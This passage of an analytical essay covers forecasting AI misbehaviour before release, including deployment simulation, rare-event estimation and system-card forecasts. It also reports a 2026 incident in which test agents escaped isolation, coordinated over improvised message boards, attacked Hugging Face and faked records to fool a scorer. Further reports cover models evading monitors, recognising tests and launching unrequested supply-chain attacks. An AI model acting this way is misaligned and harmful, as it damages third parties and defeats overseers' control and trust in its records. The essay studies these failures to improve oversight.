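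| | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The second row counts only tests of alignment, because the model never made such remarks in tests of its abilities. OpenAI reports that the copy labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The simulation's results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use on all three measures. Traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

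These results are the best evidence so far that developers can hide a test from a current model, but they have two gaps. First, the model may notice a test without writing that it has. Second, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues an older model's conversations. A model that knew its own style might notice the difference. On this second point, a later result is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models, reports a "vanishingly low" rate of metagaming when the largest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued users' conversations with GPT-5.5.

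Similar averages also don't rule out a rare clue, which is all that a patient AI would need.

### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model connected to live systems instead could delete data or leak secrets, and agents did real harm during tests in 2026.

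Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original run of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by giving a judge, GPT-5.4, the beginning of a task with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated continuation half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the model simulating the tools had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all four. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the result may not carry over to a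 judge that looks for something else. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the judge picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This comparison tests the simulated environment but not the forecast for a new model. A new model may take actions that the old one never tried, which makes the original run a less useful guide to what the tools would have returned.

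### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat this work with OpenAI's data, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The people in it had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the dishonest and misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although a difference this size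 could be due to chance.

So an auditor could use public conversations to rank problems roughly by how common they are, or to compare models from different companies. To compare models, she would need to know that WildChat works equally well for all of them. The researchers warn that it may suit OpenAI's models best, since people wrote its messages to earlier versions of ChatGPT.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

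Even a perfect simulation will usually miss a very rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the probability that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 10 million conversations, researchers would need to examine about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a billion conversations, it would occur about 100 times. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

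*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures that haven't yet occurred. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely a message is to produce a particular harmful reply, even if they never see the model give it. Jones and colleagues call this the message's elicitation probability. A thousand messages that all get harmless replies still have different elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these suggest how high the probabilities would be in a larger set of messages.

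Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one message in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants, which they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest message in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100. The logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2 in base 10, and the formula implies that it will halve again with every tenfold increase.

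| Number of messages | Probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 messages would probably see no failures. But she could forecast that 100,000 messages would include one message that produces a harmful reply about a third of the time.

Harm can also come from many messages that are each nearly safe. If the elicitation probabilities of n messages are p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

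$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 messages at 1 in 100,000 each, this is about 63%, though no single message looks dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small part of each set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger part. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings they tried, though, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest.

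They also forecast misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many sets of instructions from imaginary customers. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the test set made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

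Combining this approach with deployment simulation would take a lot of computation. Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little, but a model can lie about a tool in countless ways, so the researchers would have to generate many replies to each message and grade them all. Jones and colleagues tried a small version of this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

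The extrapolation also assumes that later messages resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. I think it is most likely to fail for an AI that misbehaves only under a specific condition. If an AI always sabotages one rare kind of task and never anything else, the other tasks will have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the exception can't be predicted from their highest values. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely as messages become more provocative.

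Several newer methods aim to measure small probabilities with fewer replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the change. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply once in 10 times and the original would give it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and breaks the path to a rare reply into stages. If a model passes each of six stages one time in ten, the whole path has a probability of one in a million, but researchers can estimate each stage from a modest sample.

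Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause replies partway through, use the model's internal activity to judge which ones are heading towards the failure, and sample more continuations of those. All three methods can estimate how likely a failure is only after someone has specified it. They would help an overseer who fears a particular catastrophe, but she would need another way to discover failures nobody has thought of.

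### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulated rates of misbehaviour before it knows the outcomes, which gives outsiders forecasts to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies, or 56 per 100,000, would violate the harassment policy if no other safeguards intervened. It described the method as experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant.

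In July, the GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, far fewer than the forecast for GPT-5.5. Most of the fall must come from changes in how OpenAI runs or grades the simulation, because the same card found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. OpenAI says such changes prevented it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, and that it will make such checks a priority for future cards.

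OpenAI's main forecasts in the GPT-5.6 card were for modest changes. OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall by about 40%. It also expected Sol to misrepresent its work about 30% less often and to conceal uncertainty 10% less often. The simulation produced no calculator hacking. OpenAI reported a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for the number of categories, so with 20 categories, about two would pass this test by chance.

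OpenAI also used GPT-5.5 to check the simulated environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

According to the card, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring found increases of a similar size when employees used Sol for real work. The simulation was only partly a forecast, since some of its tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol. OpenAI released Sol despite the increases, on the grounds that the absolute rates were still low.

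By contrast, the simulation for the next flagship predicted a fall in serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol over more than 54,000 of these coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instruct it to. The monitor that flags misbehaviour in these simulations relies largely on that reasoning, so some of the fall in flags may come from misbehaviour it missed. The GPT-5.5 card had already reported a related weakness in the monitor, which gave fewer than half of the serious cases of a kind of misbehaviour their proper rating when OpenAI removed the description of that kind from its instructions.

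Astra also did better than Sol in other alignment tests, which makes it more likely that its behaviour really improved. OpenAI could learn more by grading both models again with their reasoning hidden, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat. If Astra still received about half as many flags as Sol, the difference could not be due to Astra's reasoning revealing less.

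## AI agents that exceeded their authorization in 2026

OpenAI forecasts how its models will behave once people use them, but in July 2026 some of its models did serious damage while the company was still testing them. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The relevant disposition is staying within authorized scope, which means using only the systems and methods the overseer has allowed, even if the agent can't finish its task that way.

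### What OpenAI had measured beforehand

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives a program with a particular security flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The instructions allow no other method. OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its models' abilities, so it switched off safeguards that are present in the versions customers use and relied on isolation instead. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a separate environment without direct internet access. It could install software from a shared internal service, but OpenAI did not intend it to contact other agents.

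ExploitGym measures a capability. After the July incident, OpenAI built its first test of how often agents attack other systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. The company's earlier simulations of employees' coding work had shown GPT-5.6 Sol taking seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, but they didn't cover hacking tests, and a different model did most of the damage in the incident.

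OpenAI had a record of its agents' past behaviour. In May, agents in training began using the software service to leave each other messages, and some found a way onto the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they had used, and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

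Agents disposed to look for a way out will look for another when the first one closes, so the repairs would have been enough only if the agents had found the gaps by accident. The June record came from the same test and involved the same research model, so it was unusually good evidence of what would happen in July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or understand what it meant.

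### What the agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's records. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that some had set up a new message board by July 8. About 1,200 agents used it over the next few days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

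Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. By the time OpenAI was alerted to suspicious activity on July 19, agents had also broken into its research systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

### Why they did it

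The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

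Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol throughout to read the records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them about an incident it had taken part in.

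Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the board.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote this in its reasoning, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

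In one case, an agent stopped because nobody had authorized it to harm Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on an improvised message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. The first agent seems to have had some disposition to respect authorization, but it was wrong about who could give it. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the improvised message boards grew out of this training. The same model might have passed a test of whether an agent working alone asks before exceeding its instructions.

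The agents knew they were in a test, but this did not restrain them. In the model by Chen and colleagues, a misaligned AI behaves better when it might be in a test because the overseer could reject it for behaving badly. These agents were trying to pass, and they expected an automated scorer to judge them. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. But an overseer predicting an AI's choices from its past behaviour may have to rely on the same records.

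### Rates measured one agent at a time

Even an accurate forecast for a single agent could have been badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 working alone would set up a message board, a rate that a thousand separate tests would probably miss. If OpenAI then ran 20,000 agents at once, the probability that at least one would do it is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%$$

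Once the board exists, the other agents might join an attack that none of them would have started, so the original rate no longer predicts what they will do. A forecaster would need to test groups of agents and give them as much time as they will have in the real run.

Instructions also seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments with OpenAI's new test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, which is a good reason to specify those conditions in any forecast. But if half of the agents would attack without those conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 200, or 100 of 20,000 agents. OpenAI also designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the test may work less well on the next kind of failure.

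The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour using what it learned from its investigation. The outside investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. That is the question an overseer would most want to answer before running such a model again.

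### When the test itself does harm

In the game-theoretic models, a test has no consequences outside itself. Alice's programmer can run Bobble's AI in a sandbox and throw away the result. In July 2026, the sandbox in a real test failed, and the failure harmed a company that had no part in the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in another cybersecurity test. Agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the institute switched off Sol's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) and gave the agents live internet access to make their conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope.

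The institute identified 19 cases of unsanctioned action, two by Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes the institute as saying that the agents had acted against "real people and organisations", though it knew of no real-world harm. On October 1, UK AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

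Real access makes a test more realistic, but it also means that every failure the test detects can do real harm. An overseer needs roughly 3/r runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with rate r, and she should expect to see it about three times in those runs, however rare it is. If the behaviour is an attack on a stranger's computers, she can't measure how often it happens without causing some attacks. Stopping after the first attack would still leave one person with the harm she was trying to prevent.

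### Astra in the institute's simulation

A full simulation avoids this problem because the targets aren't real. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute used one to test whether the model, again with the cyber classifiers off, would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

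We can conclude that Astra, without its classifiers, will sometimes attack out-of-scope targets in this kind of situation, and more than four times as often as Sol. The comparison is probably more reliable than either rate, since any flaws in the simulation were present for both models. But Astra may have been better at noticing those flaws, and if it realised that the targets were fake, it may have attacked more freely than it would in reality. That possibility is not very reassuring, because in July agents that knew they were in a test attacked real systems.

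OpenAI can use the 29.2% figure to judge how much Astra's safeguards may have to stop. The figure doesn't predict how often the released model will attack anyone, because customers get Astra with safeguards and few will put it in a situation like the institute's.

By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, over 54,218 simulated coding tasks. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages.

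The two results are compatible, because they describe different conditions. Which model exceeds its scope more often overall depends on how often each condition arises. Suppose a share w of an agent's tasks resemble the institute's test and the rest resemble ordinary coding. As a rough illustration, if we treat each flag as one task in which the model exceeded its scope, Astra does worse overall when

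$$29.2\%\,w+0.063\%\,(1-w)>6.3\%\,w+0.135\%\,(1-w)$$

which holds when w is above 0.31%, or about one task in 320. A flag for misusing a credential and an attack on other people's software are not equally serious, so the real comparison would need to weigh them. With such weights, even fewer tasks like the institute's might be enough to make Astra the more dangerous model. An average over coding tasks would hardly register them.

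### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that the company dropped the plan because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

The model exceeded its scope in tests. To justify withholding it, OpenAI also has to forecast that it might do the same with customers, and this forecast can be quite uncertain. If p is the chance that release would lead to a serious breach, L the harm from the breach and B the benefit of release, OpenAI should withhold the model when pL is greater than B. If a breach would do 100 times as much harm as release would do good, any p above 1% justifies withholding the model. It would then be right to withhold every model with a p of 2%, although 49 out of 50 of them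 would have caused no breach.

Nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harmless, as with any AI that an overseer rejects. But OpenAI could check the forecast indirectly by running the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which has a record with real users. If the tests greatly overstate how often GPT-6 Astra exceeds its scope in use, they probably do so for its successor too, assuming both models react to being tested in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and a newer model may recognise more of the tests.

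I think a failed test is usually harder to explain away than a passed one. A model may pass only because it noticed the test. If it exceeds its authorization, either it didn't notice the test or it didn't expect the violation to count against it. But Hsu and Arnesen found that some models do worse in tests than in comparable real use, so a failure can also mislead.

A model can be dangerous to run even if the public never gets access to it. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model behind most of the July attack, and OpenAI had already decided not to release it. The important decision was whether to run thousands of copies of it in a test with safeguards off and no monitor reading their reasoning.

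OpenAI has since changed how it makes that decision. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and says it restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a monitor can work without predicting what an agent would do in a situation nobody has seen, but it has to recognise a violation quickly enough for people to stop it. In July, agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to having administrative access across several of its systems in less than 13 hours.
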